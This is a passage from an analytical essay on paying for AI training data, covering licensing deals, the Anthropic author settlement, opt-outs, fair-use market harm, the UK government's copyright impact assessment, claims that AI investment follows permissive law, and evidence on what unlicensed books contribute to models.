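| News | News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | $250 million over five years |
| News | New York Times and Google, 2023 | $100 million |
| Users' posts | Reddit and several buyers, by early 2024 | $203 million over two to three years |
| Academic and professional books | Wiley and AI developers, 2024 | $44 million |

These add up to about $600 million, though the News Corp payments continue until 2029. The New York Times contract may not belong in the table. Kelly counts it as an AI deal, but the Times described it in 2023 as a partnership on distribution, subscriptions and marketing.

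Most of the sellers of licences are large. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, calls News Corp's contract an exception and says that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves". Kelly is more positive about the contract, which brings in about $50 million a year at almost no cost. He thinks that may be more profit than most of News Corp's publications make. But he also says mid-sized publishers are squeezed, because they lack the lawyers of large publishers and, unlike small ones, want more than for readers to find them.

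OpenAI was the most active early buyer of licences, signing contracts with the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde*, Axel Springer, News Corp and Reddit. Other companies have since signed deals, including Meta, which has a multi-year contract with the magazine publisher Condé Nast (Davies 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

The buyers' accounts are of limited help in working out what they pay for content. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares, and the headline figures in its filing cover revenue, computing and pay, not content. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives that revenue for the first half of the year and says the company owed at least $269 billion for future computing. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 leaked in June, and The Deep Dive's *Leaked* (2026) gives total costs of $34 billion. Sellers have disclosed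 more. The Reddit figure above comes from the company's filing when it went public in 2024.

OpenAI's accounts do not list spending on content separately, but its News Corp contract costs about $50 million a year, or 0.15% of what the company spent in 2025. Developers could therefore afford many more contracts like it. This answers the objection that licences for large archives would bankrupt the leading companies, but it does not show how much it would cost to reach all the other rights holders.

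### What the developer is buying

A payment supports the claim about training licences only if it would stop once the law let everyone train for free. Most contracts cover several things, and many of the payments would continue after that change.

| What the developer pays for | Would it still pay if training were free for all? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to copy works for training | No | HarperCollins's licence for older non-fiction books |
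| Access to material it can't otherwise get | Yes | Reddit's data feed |
| Use of current pages to answer questions | Probably, because this is a separate use | Gannett's contract with Perplexity |
| An end to a legal claim | Only if the claim is about something besides training | Anthropic's settlement with authors |

Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, so a developer that pays Reddit is buying an orderly supply of posts from the company that controls the servers, not permission from the copyright owners. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) describes a clearer case of paying for access, in which SpaceX discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its model Grok. No change in copyright law would make such records free, because their owners never published them. In Europe the main obstacle to the sale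 would be privacy law.

Payments for live retrieval, in which an AI system answers questions from current web pages, are growing. Perplexity, an AI search company, licensed articles from Gannett's *USA Today* and more than 200 local newspapers and put them into its web browser. Yelp's contract with OpenAI also lets users who ask for a plumber request a quote inside the answer. This brings Yelp possible customers, much as Google News brought newspapers readers.

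By Kelly's count, the vast majority of the deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas roughly 40% to 50% of deals now emphasize it. The decline may be smaller than it sounds, because a contract can include training without emphasizing it. Still, a decline is what one would expect if developers were paying for training partly to reduce legal risk, which looked smaller after two federal judges ruled in June 2025 that training was fair use. Developers may also have copied most of the old material already and now want current news. Kelly doesn't think demand for training data is finished, since people record more of the world every year.

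### Deals signed under threat of a lawsuit

Kupferschmid counts more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States. Some developers have made deals to avoid or end such lawsuits. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* that OpenAI and other rivals of Anthropic signed licences with publishers partly to avoid litigation, and that Anthropic had disclosed no such licences by then. Tobitt (2026) writes in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* sued OpenAI and then settled in return for a commercial contract.

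A price agreed while the law is unsettled is hard to interpret. Suppose permission to train on an archive would be worth $10 million to a developer if the law clearly required it. If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the courts will require permission, it will pay up to about $4 million now. A ruling for developers would cut that to zero, and a ruling for owners would raise it to $10 million. Today's prices are therefore lower than owners would get if the law required permission, and higher than they would get if it did not.

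Music offers the best support for the claim. Suno and Udio, which generate songs on request, trained on commercial recordings without permission. The record companies sued, and about eighteen months later, in late 2025, Warner Music settled with both startups and licensed its music to them. A few companies own most of the valuable recordings, so each startup had few parties to bargain with.

The same case also supports the developers. One of Suno's investors said that if the startup had had deals with the labels from the start, "I probably wouldn't have invested in it". On this account, Suno was able to get licences because it had first built a business without them. Under a permission rule, licensed music generators might still have appeared, but perhaps later and from the record companies or the largest technology firms. One investor's remark can't settle that, and he had an interest in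 defending what the company did.

### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers in September 2025. It settled a claim over pirated copies, though people often describe it as payment for training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup had held that training on books was fair use, and that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. He did not excuse the company for downloading more than seven million copies from pirate sites and keeping them as a permanent library, and the authors were going to trial on that claim alone.

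Only about 480,000 works qualified for Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, because each book needed a standard identifying number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Many of the pirated copies were duplicates, and many other books had never been registered. The judge gave final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The administrators scheduled the first payments for the week of 23 November, at about $2,203.56 a book. That is roughly 70% of each award, so the total should be about $3,150 a book, which authors usually have to share with their publishers. Anthropic's stock market listing made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO* (2026).

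Now apply the same sum to a training collection of five million books, roughly the number of copies that Anthropic took from the pirate site Library Genesis:

5,000,000 × $3,150 = $15.75 billion.

That is about three and a half times Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, but only 12% of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments the company held in June 2026. Whether such a bill is ruinous depends on whether it comes due before or after the developer succeeds.

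But $3,150 is not a market price for training, and a market price would probably differ. American law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 works, the possible total ran from $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic and the authors settled within that range based on how each side rated its chances at trial, and neither had to estimate what any book contributed to Claude. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it did not give Anthropic a licence to train on these books in future.

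The selection also matters because a court can award those sums only for works registered in time, and most of the books in a collection of five million would not qualify. Their owners couldn't have threatened Anthropic with the same damages, so they couldn't have bargained for the same amount. A developer with a choice also wouldn't buy all five million at one price. It would start with the books that improved the model most and stop when the next one wasn't worth its fee.

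Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Ghaffary that books cost about $20 on average and that Anthropic "should've just bought them". At that price, five million books would have cost $100 million, plus scanning. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could then have trained on them without a licence, because a company may train on copies it has lawfully bought. Neither the $20 price of a copy nor the $3,150 price of avoiding a piracy trial shows what a training licence would cost.

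The closest example of a real price for permission to train comes from HarperCollins. In late 2024 it asked some of its authors to license older non-fiction books to an AI company for three years, at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. Authors could refuse, whereas Wiley did not let its authors opt out of its deals. The HarperCollins price was higher than the settlement, but the buyer chose a limited number of titles and agreed the price before any American judge had ruled on training with a generative model.

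### Finding owners and paying them

Large publishers have sold licences and individual authors mostly haven't, and the main reason is transaction costs. Suppose a work is worth *v* to a developer, its owner would accept *r*, and reaching one contract costs *T*. A contract that covers *n* works is worth making only if

*n*(*v* − *r*) > *T*.

If a work is worth $2 to the developer, its owner would accept 50 cents, and a contract costs $3,000, a deal is worthwhile only if it covers more than 2,000 works. A publisher with 20,000 titles can sell, and the two sides share a gain of $27,000 after paying for the contract. A novelist with six books can't, because the $9 the two sides would gain is less than the contract costs.

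Three things raise *T*. Some owners can't be found, such as those of orphan works that publishers can't reissue. Rights may also be divided or unclear. A recording of a song involves at least two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recording, and each may have several owners. An older book's contract may not make clear whether the author or the publisher can license AI training, because nobody had thought of it when they signed. Finally, a file may lack metadata, the information that identifies the work and its owner. A photograph copied from one website to another often loses its caption and credit, so the developer doesn't have the owner's name.

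The Anthropic settlement gives a rough idea of what it takes to clear rights in books, which have better records than almost anything else online. The parties had to compile and publish a list of works, collect claims through a website, and let authors and publishers dispute how to split each award. The first payments were due more than a year after the agreement. Lawyers' fees came to about $210 a work. Much of that paid for the lawsuit rather than for finding rights holders, but a system with even a tenth of those costs would use up a $20 licence fee.

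### Who opts out

An opt-out avoids some of these costs, but it works only if owners know about it, have a way to use it and can rely on developers to comply.

The most common way to signal an opt-out is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the parts that automated programs shouldn't visit. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, checked these files for the websites in C4, a large public collection of web text that developers have used for training. Sites had fully blocked about 5% of all the text and 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Opt-outs are therefore concentrated among big sites with technical staff, whose owners are also best placed to sell a licence. Opting out can be a first step in negotiating one. Sites that nobody maintains are likely to stay in by default, whatever their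 owners would prefer.

The signals also conflict. Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted 45% of C4, far more than robots.txt did, so a site's terms may forbid what its robots.txt allows. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) describes uptake of newer signals made for AI as minimal, and cites a report that 30% of automated visits break the instructions in robots.txt. That figure comes from TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging automated visitors and so has an interest in the number being high.

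Low uptake of opt-outs doesn't show that most owners are content for developers to train on their work, and blocking by large sites doesn't show how the owners of small sites feel. To find out, someone would have to make opting out equally easy for everyone and see who did it.

Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for Public Knowledge and the licensing organization Creative Commons, worry more about a side effect. Owners who block AI developers often block everyone, including researchers and archives, while developers sign exclusive contracts for the best material. Macpherson and Tumadóttir expect a web that works for the largest developers and publishers and shuts out other users. This would be a drawback of licensing even if the market formed as its supporters predict.

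### Attempts to lower the cost

In the example above, a collective licence for 10,000 novelists with six books each would cover 60,000 works and produce a total gain of $90,000. That is $9 per member, so checking each novelist's rights and sending the payment would have to cost less than $9. Collectives for radio and photocopying can cover their administrative costs because they pay people year after year for many uses, and because broadcasters report what they play. A collective for training would need either high fees or very cheap administration.

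The newest licensing collective covers AI search, not training. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for material used in AI search, according to Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. The collective divides the money according to how an AI system used each publisher's pages. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, quotes the explanation that a page used only to check a fact may earn less. This method can't be carried over to training, because a trained model keeps no record of which works shaped an answer, whereas a system that answers from live pages can log the ones it opened.

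Publishers are also trying to standardize contracts, which would cut the cost of bargaining. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that the newspaper has joined SPUR, a coalition seeking common standards for AI licences. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google has been expanding a "pay-per-value" licensing programme, though some critics are sceptical of it. ProRata promises publishers a share of the revenue from AI answers that use their work, but as far as Kelly knew in September, it had not yet paid any of them.

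Paid crawling charges the program that collects the pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began testing it in July 2025. The site owner sets a price, and a crawler that requests a page receives either the page, if it agrees to pay, or a refusal that states the price. Because nobody negotiates, *T* is close to zero. The system also doesn't need to know who owns the copyright, but this means the money goes to whoever runs the site, so a blogger is paid for text on their own site but not for the same text posted on a forum. Paid crawling also can't charge for pages that developers copied years ago, or for a novel they can find on a pirate site.

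Content ID, YouTube's system for handling copyright in uploaded videos, is the usual example of automation that works. Copyright owners give YouTube reference copies of their songs and films. The system compares every upload with them, and if it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track it or take the advertising money. Owners have earned billions of dollars this way without having to find or bargain with uploaders. Small creators mostly can't use it directly, because YouTube limits access to owners with substantial catalogues.

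As YouTube does with uploaded videos, an AI developer could compare its training files with a registry of works before training and identify the owners of any matches, which would solve much of the metadata problem. Working out payments is harder, because a chatbot's subscription revenue doesn't come from any one novel. YouTube can measure how much advertising money a particular video earned and pass it to the owner of the song in it, whereas somebody would have to decide how much an AI developer owes for each work.

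Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents bargain for creators, so that a photographer's agent could agree terms with a developer's agent in seconds. That would lower *T* for people whom present markets leave out. They acknowledge new risks, such as agents colluding on prices, and want regulators to supervise the agents. But bargaining is only part of the cost, and an agent still couldn't identify the owner of an uncredited photograph. If *v* is less than *r*, faster bargaining wouldn't produce a licence.

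### The circularity problem

Licence deals also serve as evidence in American law. Under the fourth fair use factor, copyright owners argue that copying harms the market for training licences, among other markets. But a developer owes a licence fee only if its use wasn't fair, so counting the lost fee as harm assumes what the court has to decide.

Courts considered whether lost licence fees weigh against fair use long before AI. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles, and publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house. The appeals court counted the lost fees as harm to the publishers, but it limited such harm to markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. It reasoned that copying is less fair when there is an easy way to pay for it. A dissenting judge replied that the market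 would develop only if courts first rejected fair use.

Judges in the AI cases have disagreed about whether lost training fees count as market harm. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria refused to count them. In *Bartz*, Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act didn't entitle authors to it. In 2025, the trial judge in the ROSS case did count harm to a potential market for AI training data, even though Thomson Reuters had not sold its headnotes for that purpose. The appeals court's ruling against ROSS rested on ROSS's aim of competing directly with Westlaw, which doesn't raise the circularity problem. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that how copyright applies to training "has not been authoritatively resolved" (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

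The Copyright Office took a position close to *Texaco* in its 2025 report. It said unlicensed copying should count against the developer where owners offer workable licences for training. If the barriers to licensing can't be overcome, the Office reasoned, there is no working market to harm, and the market-harm factor may favour fair use.

This avoids the circularity by asking a factual question, whether a market exists or soon will. But it also gives owners and developers a reason to influence the answer. An owner gains by selling a few licences and announcing them, even at low prices, because they help to prove that a market exists. A developer that signs a licence will find it harder to argue that licensing is impossible, so it has reason to describe the contract as payment for access or retrieval, or not to sign at all. The Copyright Alliance's list and the developers' claims that licensing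 is impossible are both partly meant to persuade judges, and neither is a neutral survey of the market.

The Office's test would also give different results for different owners. A publisher with 20,000 titles can show that it sells licences, so a developer that copied its books without paying would be at a disadvantage in court. A novelist with six books, whom no developer has approached, can't show this, and a court might find the copying fair because nobody could have licensed the books cheaply. A collective representing such novelists could get them legal protection as well as fees, even if the fees were only a few dollars each.

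## The UK impact assessment and the claim that AI investment follows permissive law

The British government planned to legislate on whether AI developers need a licence for training, a question American judges are deciding case by case. It therefore had to predict how creators and AI companies would respond to each possible law. Its economic impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sets out the evidence officials found. Much of that evidence concerns the developers' main incentive claim, that AI investment goes where copyright law is most permissive.

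### From a preferred option to none

Developers who train models in Britain usually need permission to copy copyrighted works, because the British exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on four options. It could leave the law unchanged, require licences for every model sold in Britain (even one trained abroad), introduce a broad exception, or introduce an exception with an opt-out. It preferred the last option, which resembles the European Union's rule and would also have required developers to disclose more about their training data.

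The UK government received 11,520 responses to its consultation, and most rejected its preferred option, according to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The count is a poor guide to public opinion, because most responses came from the creative industries and many repeated template letters. But some AI developers and researchers also opposed the option, because it was stricter than the law in rival countries and so wouldn't bring training to Britain. Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, objected that transaction costs would keep developers from licensing works that owners had reserved.

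Parliament then required the government to assess the four options, and officials published the result on 18 March 2026. They put no money value on any option and named no preferred one. The government also announced that it no longer preferred the exception with an opt-out. Officials said they lacked good evidence on several points:

- how the licensing market is developing, in Britain and abroad, and what the contracts cover
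- how many owners would use an opt-out
- what licences for a whole training set would cost, compared with what developers earn in Britain
- how copyright affects firms that adapt existing models or train narrow ones
- how far copyright discourages other businesses from using AI
- whether AI will replace creative workers or make them more productive

The government promised more research. Seven months later Caroline Dinenage, chair of the parliamentary culture committee, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their work online.

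### How much depends on other countries' law

British officials know of no leading general-purpose model trained in a British data centre. Developers mostly train their models in countries such as the United States and then sell them in Britain. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over a model trained abroad and lost in the High Court in 2025. It has since taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

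As long as developers can do this, British law on training has little effect on them. Officials therefore considered each option under two assumptions about the rest of the world.

| Option | If developers can keep training abroad without licences | If licensing becomes normal abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Few licences for openly available work | More licences |
| Licences for every model sold in Britain | More payment, unless developers withdraw their models | Smaller effect, because developers already buy licences |
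| Broad exception | Small loss for owners, and some gain for small British developers | Britain attracts more training, and owners lose more income |
| Exception with opt-out | Little change | Britain attracts some training, and owners may lose some income |

The table shows a weakness in the case for an exception. An exception attracts training only if it is looser than the law elsewhere. If American courts keep finding that training is fair use, a British exception would give developers nothing new. If they rule against developers, Britain would become attractive, but British copyright owners would lose potential licence fees. The investment gain and the loss to creators are therefore likely to be large in the same circumstances.

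Requiring licences for every model sold in Britain would stop developers from avoiding the law by training abroad, but they could stop selling in Britain instead. Their choice would depend partly on whether other countries also require licences, because a training licence costs the same however many countries the model is sold in. Suppose the licence costs £300 million, and a developer makes £200 million in Britain and £800 million in the European Union. If only Britain requires the licence, the developer stops selling there. If the EU requires it too, the developer buys the licence and keeps selling in both.

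As an example of withdrawal, officials cited Meta's 2024 decision not to release a Llama model in the European Union, which Meta blamed on unpredictable regulation. They also acknowledged that leading developers had not left Europe over its newer transparency rules.

### Checking the figures

The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the British economy in 2024, about twelve times as much as the AI sector. But £62 billion of that came from software and IT services, a category that includes AI developers, so an exception might help part of the sector it is supposed to threaten. The other creative industries contributed £84 billion. Software also raises the average rate of AI use. In December 2025, 43% of creative businesses used AI, compared with 25% of all businesses, but the rate was 56% in software and IT and 12% in music, performing and visual arts.

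Officials projected that the AI sector would contribute £20 billion to £90 billion in 2030. They took its 2024 contribution of £11.8 billion and applied growth rates from earlier technologies, such as railways and mobile phones:

11.8 × 1.10⁶ = 20.9 and 11.8 × 1.40⁶ = 88.8.

Neither growth rate depends on copyright, so the range does not show how much a change in the law would add or take away. The result also depends heavily on the rate chosen. The sector grew by 79% a year between 2022 and 2024, under the existing law. At that rate it would reach £388 billion in 2030, which is not believable.

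About 1% of British firms told the Office for National Statistics, the government's statistics agency, that copyright risk was delaying or preventing their use of AI (3% said that regulation was a barrier, and 37% of those named copyright). This is decent evidence that copyright directly discourages few firms from using AI, but it isn't evidence about developers. Only about 22% of the firms that use AI developed it in-house, and 44% use ready-made software. Copyright could keep all training of leading models out of Britain without those firms noticing, because they buy models trained abroad.

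The most misleading figure compares spending on training data with investment in AI. Sellers of training datasets earned £2.2 billion worldwide, about 1% of the £197 billion invested in AI in 2024. Officials correctly inferred that data isn't a major cost at present. But developers paid nothing for most of the copyrighted work in their training sets, so the £2.2 billion doesn't include it, and the 1% can't be used to predict what licences would cost. At the rate of the Anthropic settlement, which isn't a market price, five million books would cost over five times the revenue of the entire dataset market.

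### Who paid for the surveys

Interested parties paid for many of the surveys that officials relied on. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members are technology companies, commissioned a poll of 500 people working in British AI, 83% of whom expected a duty to disclose training data to delay AI services. When officials reported this figure, they warned that most of CCIA's members want an exception. Microsoft paid for a survey by the research firm Public First in which 39% of firms that already mine data called legal risk a barrier to using more AI. ACT, a trade body for smaller technology firms, reported that nearly 60% of British and European developers had delayed launches because of regulation. Neither the Public First survey nor ACT's shows how much of the problem was due to copyright.

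Creators' organizations produced striking numbers too. In a report by the Independent Society of Musicians, a professional body, 99% of the creators surveyed said developers had scraped their work without consent. But in a survey by a collecting society for artists, only 22% said their work had been used for AI training, and 63% were unsure. Musicians and artists are different groups, but developers disclose so little that it's doubtful nearly every musician could know whether their work had been scraped. The 99% figure probably reflects who chose to respond and what they suspect.

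One of the academic citations doesn't fit the claim it is cited for. Officials cited Goldberg and Lam for the view that permissive copyright may weaken incentives and reduce the supply of human-made work. But Goldberg and Lam studied a stock-image company that changed its own policy, not a change in copyright law, so they measured the effect of competition from AI pictures. They only suggested that copyright protection could help human artists. The officials' conclusion follows from this result only if a stricter law would make AI pictures much scarcer or more expensive, which is unlikely if developers can train abroad.

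### Where the British investment forecast comes from

*Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (Europe Economics, 2025), also commissioned by CCIA, forecasts that a commercial exception for text and data mining (TDM) would add £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion of investment. Australia's Productivity Commission called this increase very modest.

Europe Economics started from expected global AI investment of $320 billion in 2025 and Britain's usual share of 2%, or $6.4 billion. Using CCIA's poll, it classed $4.3 billion of that as dependent on data mining. It assumed that the full $4.3 billion would arrive if Britain had an exception, and that without one this investment would either stop growing, at $3.2 billion, or fall to $1.9 billion. The differences are $1.1 billion and $2.4 billion, which convert to the published range.

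The forecast therefore assumes that AI investment follows permissive law, which is the claim people cite it to prove. That assumption is questionable, because the AI sector's contribution to the economy more than doubled in 2024, when Britain also had no commercial exception. Exceptions in other countries may have made Britain's law a bigger disadvantage since then, but the model doesn't measure that.

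The poll is the closest the study comes to evidence of behaviour. If other countries protected data mining and Britain didn't, 66% of respondents said some of their projects would have to take place abroad, and 25% said many would. The respondents work in the industry that wanted the exception, and they answered while the government was deciding whether to grant it.

The forecast can at least be tested. Britain didn't introduce an exception in 2025, so if the forecast is right, total AI investment there was $4.0 billion to $5.3 billion that year instead of $6.4 billion. That is 1.3% to 1.7% of the expected global total instead of 2%. The share is the better test, because a worldwide boom would raise the amount regardless of UK law. A share that stayed at 2% would count against the forecast. A lower share would fit it, but could also be the result of expensive electricity.

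### Comparing countries with different laws

*Europe's Copyright Trap Stalls AI Ambitions*, an article from the think tank CEPA, links Europe's opt-out to a gap in AI investment. American companies and investors put over €101 billion into AI in 2024, and European ones put in €18 billion. But the United States also has the largest technology companies and far more venture capital, and either could produce the gap even if copyright had no effect.

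Britain doesn't fit this argument well. Its law on commercial data mining is stricter than the European Union's, yet it has the largest AI sector in Europe. In the ranking that British officials use, it is third in the world, behind the United States and China but ahead of Japan and Singapore, whose copyright exceptions for data mining are among the broadest anywhere. China's copyright statute has no express exception for commercial data mining. Copyright may still matter, since Britain might have done even better with a looser law, but these cases show that other advantages can outweigh its effect.

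British companies' share of the developers of notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24, and to zero in 2025. Officials think copyright is probably a barrier, but they also mention energy costs and access to computing power. Much of the fall happened while British law hardly changed. Looser laws elsewhere could have made Britain less attractive, but so could the sharply rising cost of training, which favours countries with very large technology companies.

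Several studies have compared many countries. The most relevant early one, *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2015), used publication records to measure the share of each country's academic research that involved data mining. The share was significantly lower where researchers needed the copyright owner's express consent. Among the countries that required consent, it was also lower where the rule of law was stronger. This second result strengthens the copyright explanation, since a consent rule should deter researchers most where people obey the law and courts enforce it.

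Countries that require consent may also differ from those that don't in other ways, such as how much they spend on computer science. A university researcher in Paris can't easily do the copying in another country, so the law may stop the project, but an AI company can rent computers abroad and carry on. This difference would make copyright's effect on research look larger than its effect on AI products.

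Peukert's analysis for the European Parliament includes a comparison closer to the AI industry. Countries with broader exceptions had about 0.5% faster growth in AI research, patents and start-ups. British officials cited this association without giving its size. If the 0.5% is an annual difference in growth, a country with a broader exception would be about 5% ahead after ten years. The result is also only a correlation. Governments that want an AI industry tend to fund research and subsidize computing as well as change copyright law, so the subsidies might explain the faster growth.

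A 2017 study by Palmedo, which officials also cite, found that technology and hardware firms spent 5.25% more on research and development in countries with fair use. Separating the effect of the law from other differences between countries is at least as hard here, because few countries have fair use and one of them is the United States. Officials also cite research that strong intellectual property protection attracts foreign investment, as a reason for caution about a broad exception. Both findings are associations, and neither shows what would happen to investment in AI if Britain changed its law.

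Supporters of an exception most often cite Japan, which adopted one in 2018, and Singapore, which did so in 2021. Both are imperfect tests of the claim. Japan's exception doesn't cover uses that would unreasonably harm copyright owners, so it is less permissive than people often suggest. Singapore's government paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their electricity use, so even the most permissive copyright law could not have brought in much computing at that time.

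The British consultation may offer a better test than these comparisons. In December 2024 investors learned that the government favoured an exception, and in March 2026 they learned that it no longer did. Some British AI firms train models on publicly available text, while others only build products on models they buy. If copyright law drives investment, money should have shifted towards the firms that train models after the first announcement and away from them after the second. Both groups face the same electricity prices and the same economy, so comparing them would avoid many of the problems with comparisons between countries.

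### Training, developing and running models

The claim that AI investment will move abroad covers three activities, and a company can do each in a different country. Training involves copying the data. Development includes designing the model and deciding how to train it, which people can do without handling the data. Running the finished model takes large data centres but doesn't involve copying the training set again.

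Firms such as Google DeepMind already have British staff who develop leading models, but they train those models in other countries. British officials value the development of leading models at about £2 billion a year. British copyright law may have led firms to do the copying abroad, but it hasn't led them to move their staff. Smaller developers are less able to train abroad, because renting computers and getting legal advice there takes up a larger share of their budgets. Officials think the law may harm these developers more than the American companies that lobby against it, although there is little evidence on this.

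Australia provides a partial test. In April 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the Australian treasurer to discuss plans that included data centres, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). By July the company had tied a $21.6 billion investment to certainty about copyright, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). In September, with the law unchanged, Anthropic signed a long-term lease in the country's largest data centre project, which a Singapore-based developer is building west of Brisbane for about $30 billion. The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026) reports that Anthropic will use the leased space to run Claude. In the same week, an OpenAI executive said the company couldn't invest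 in training centres in Australia under its copyright law.

These two decisions are consistent, because a company needs an Australian exception to train a model there on unlicensed work but not to run one. A forecast of billions in lost investment therefore has to separate spending on training from spending on running models, since only the first clearly depends on copyright. This is an imperfect test, however, since ministers were still considering changes, and Anthropic may have signed partly because it expected some of them.

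Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told The Queenslander that he doubted AI companies would put much effort into training models in Australia even if the law changed. He thinks they want the change because other countries would copy it. If he is right, Australia could give up its permission rule and get little training in return.

### Estimates worth hundreds of billions

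The largest numbers in the debate come from two 2026 studies of the European Union. One is *The Battle for Data* (Biga 2026), a policy brief that the Lisbon Council think tank published with funding from Meta. Biga estimates the extra economic output that Europe could gain from AI by 2035. In his central scenario, an exception with no restrictions would bring €1.2 trillion. The present rule, which lets owners opt out, would bring €942 billion, or €258 billion less. The €942 billion is measured against a rule that requires permission for everything.

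Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* (2026), which CCIA Europe and Google commissioned, also uses a figure of €1.2 trillion, the firm's own earlier forecast of the annual gain from widespread use of generative AI. The firm says that €600 billion of Europe's opportunity depends on data mining.

Implement Consulting Group expects €1.2 trillion a year under the present opt-out, whereas Biga expects the same amount only if there is no opt-out. If both numbers refer to the total gain from AI, Biga's arithmetic implies that Europe would gain nothing under a permission rule, because the whole €1.2 trillion is a gain over that rule. That is hard to believe, since British businesses already use AI under a permission rule. Most of the gain comes from using models, which companies can train elsewhere. A European permission rule could remove much of the gain only if it also kept foreign models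 out or made all models much worse.

Biga warns that strict rules will drive firms to more permissive countries because technology capital moves easily. He also argues that changing Europe's present law would deter investment by upsetting companies' existing plans. The second argument supports keeping whatever law a country already has. In Australia, where publishers and songwriters have planned around the permission rule, it counts against a new exception.

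### What unlicensed work is worth to a model

Developers will try harder to avoid a permission rule if their models would be much worse without unlicensed work. If their models would be only slightly worse, a developer in Britain could leave that work out.

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, studied Books3, a collection of pirated books that some developers have used for training. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google on 12,916 books, some in Books3 and some not. They showed the models passages with a name removed and asked them to fill it in. A model that has never seen the book usually has to guess.

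Famous books are more likely to be in Books3, and models can also learn about them from reviews and quotations, so simply comparing books in the collection with books outside it would be unfair. Jia and Nagaraj instead used differences in Books3's coverage by year of publication, which has little to do with how well known a particular book is. They found that models were significantly better at filling in names from books in Books3. The improvement was larger for less popular books and differed between models.

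This qualifies the developers' claim that any single work is worth almost nothing. Novels may be interchangeable for teaching a model to write well, but a model that is supposed to know an obscure novel needs that novel, because its details may appear nowhere else. Few users ask about obscure novels, however, so this knowledge may have little commercial value. A test of missing names also doesn't show whether the books made the models better at anything else.

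Researchers have also trained models without unlicensed work. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of text that is either out of copyright or openly licensed, meaning that its owners let anyone use it on conditions such as giving credit. It includes research papers, computer code, books and encyclopedias. The team trained two models on this text, each with seven billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing power.

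So a developer can build a useful model without unlicensed text. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, two years before these models, and seven billion parameters is small. The supply of open text may also run short. At about four characters per token (the short pieces of text that models process), eight terabytes is roughly two trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A developer relying on open text would have to reuse it many times or add other material, such as text written by models that may have been trained on unlicensed work.

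In 2023 AI developers told a parliamentary committee that it was "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". The Common Pile result doesn't contradict this, because its models weren't among the leading ones. Companies competing to build the best model have a reason to avoid a permission rule, but they can usually avoid it by renting a data centre abroad, without moving their staff or giving up their British customers. A British hospital that trains a narrow model on its own scans doesn't need unlicensed books, so the law gives it no reason to move.

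## The European Parliament's study and the case for a compulsory licence

A government can still use a compulsory, or statutory, licence if there are too many owners to license from individually and developers can avoid a permission rule by training abroad. Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, makes the most detailed case for one in his December 2025 analysis for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. He bases it on a model that ranks four rules by their combined value to users, AI firms and creators.

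### How the model works

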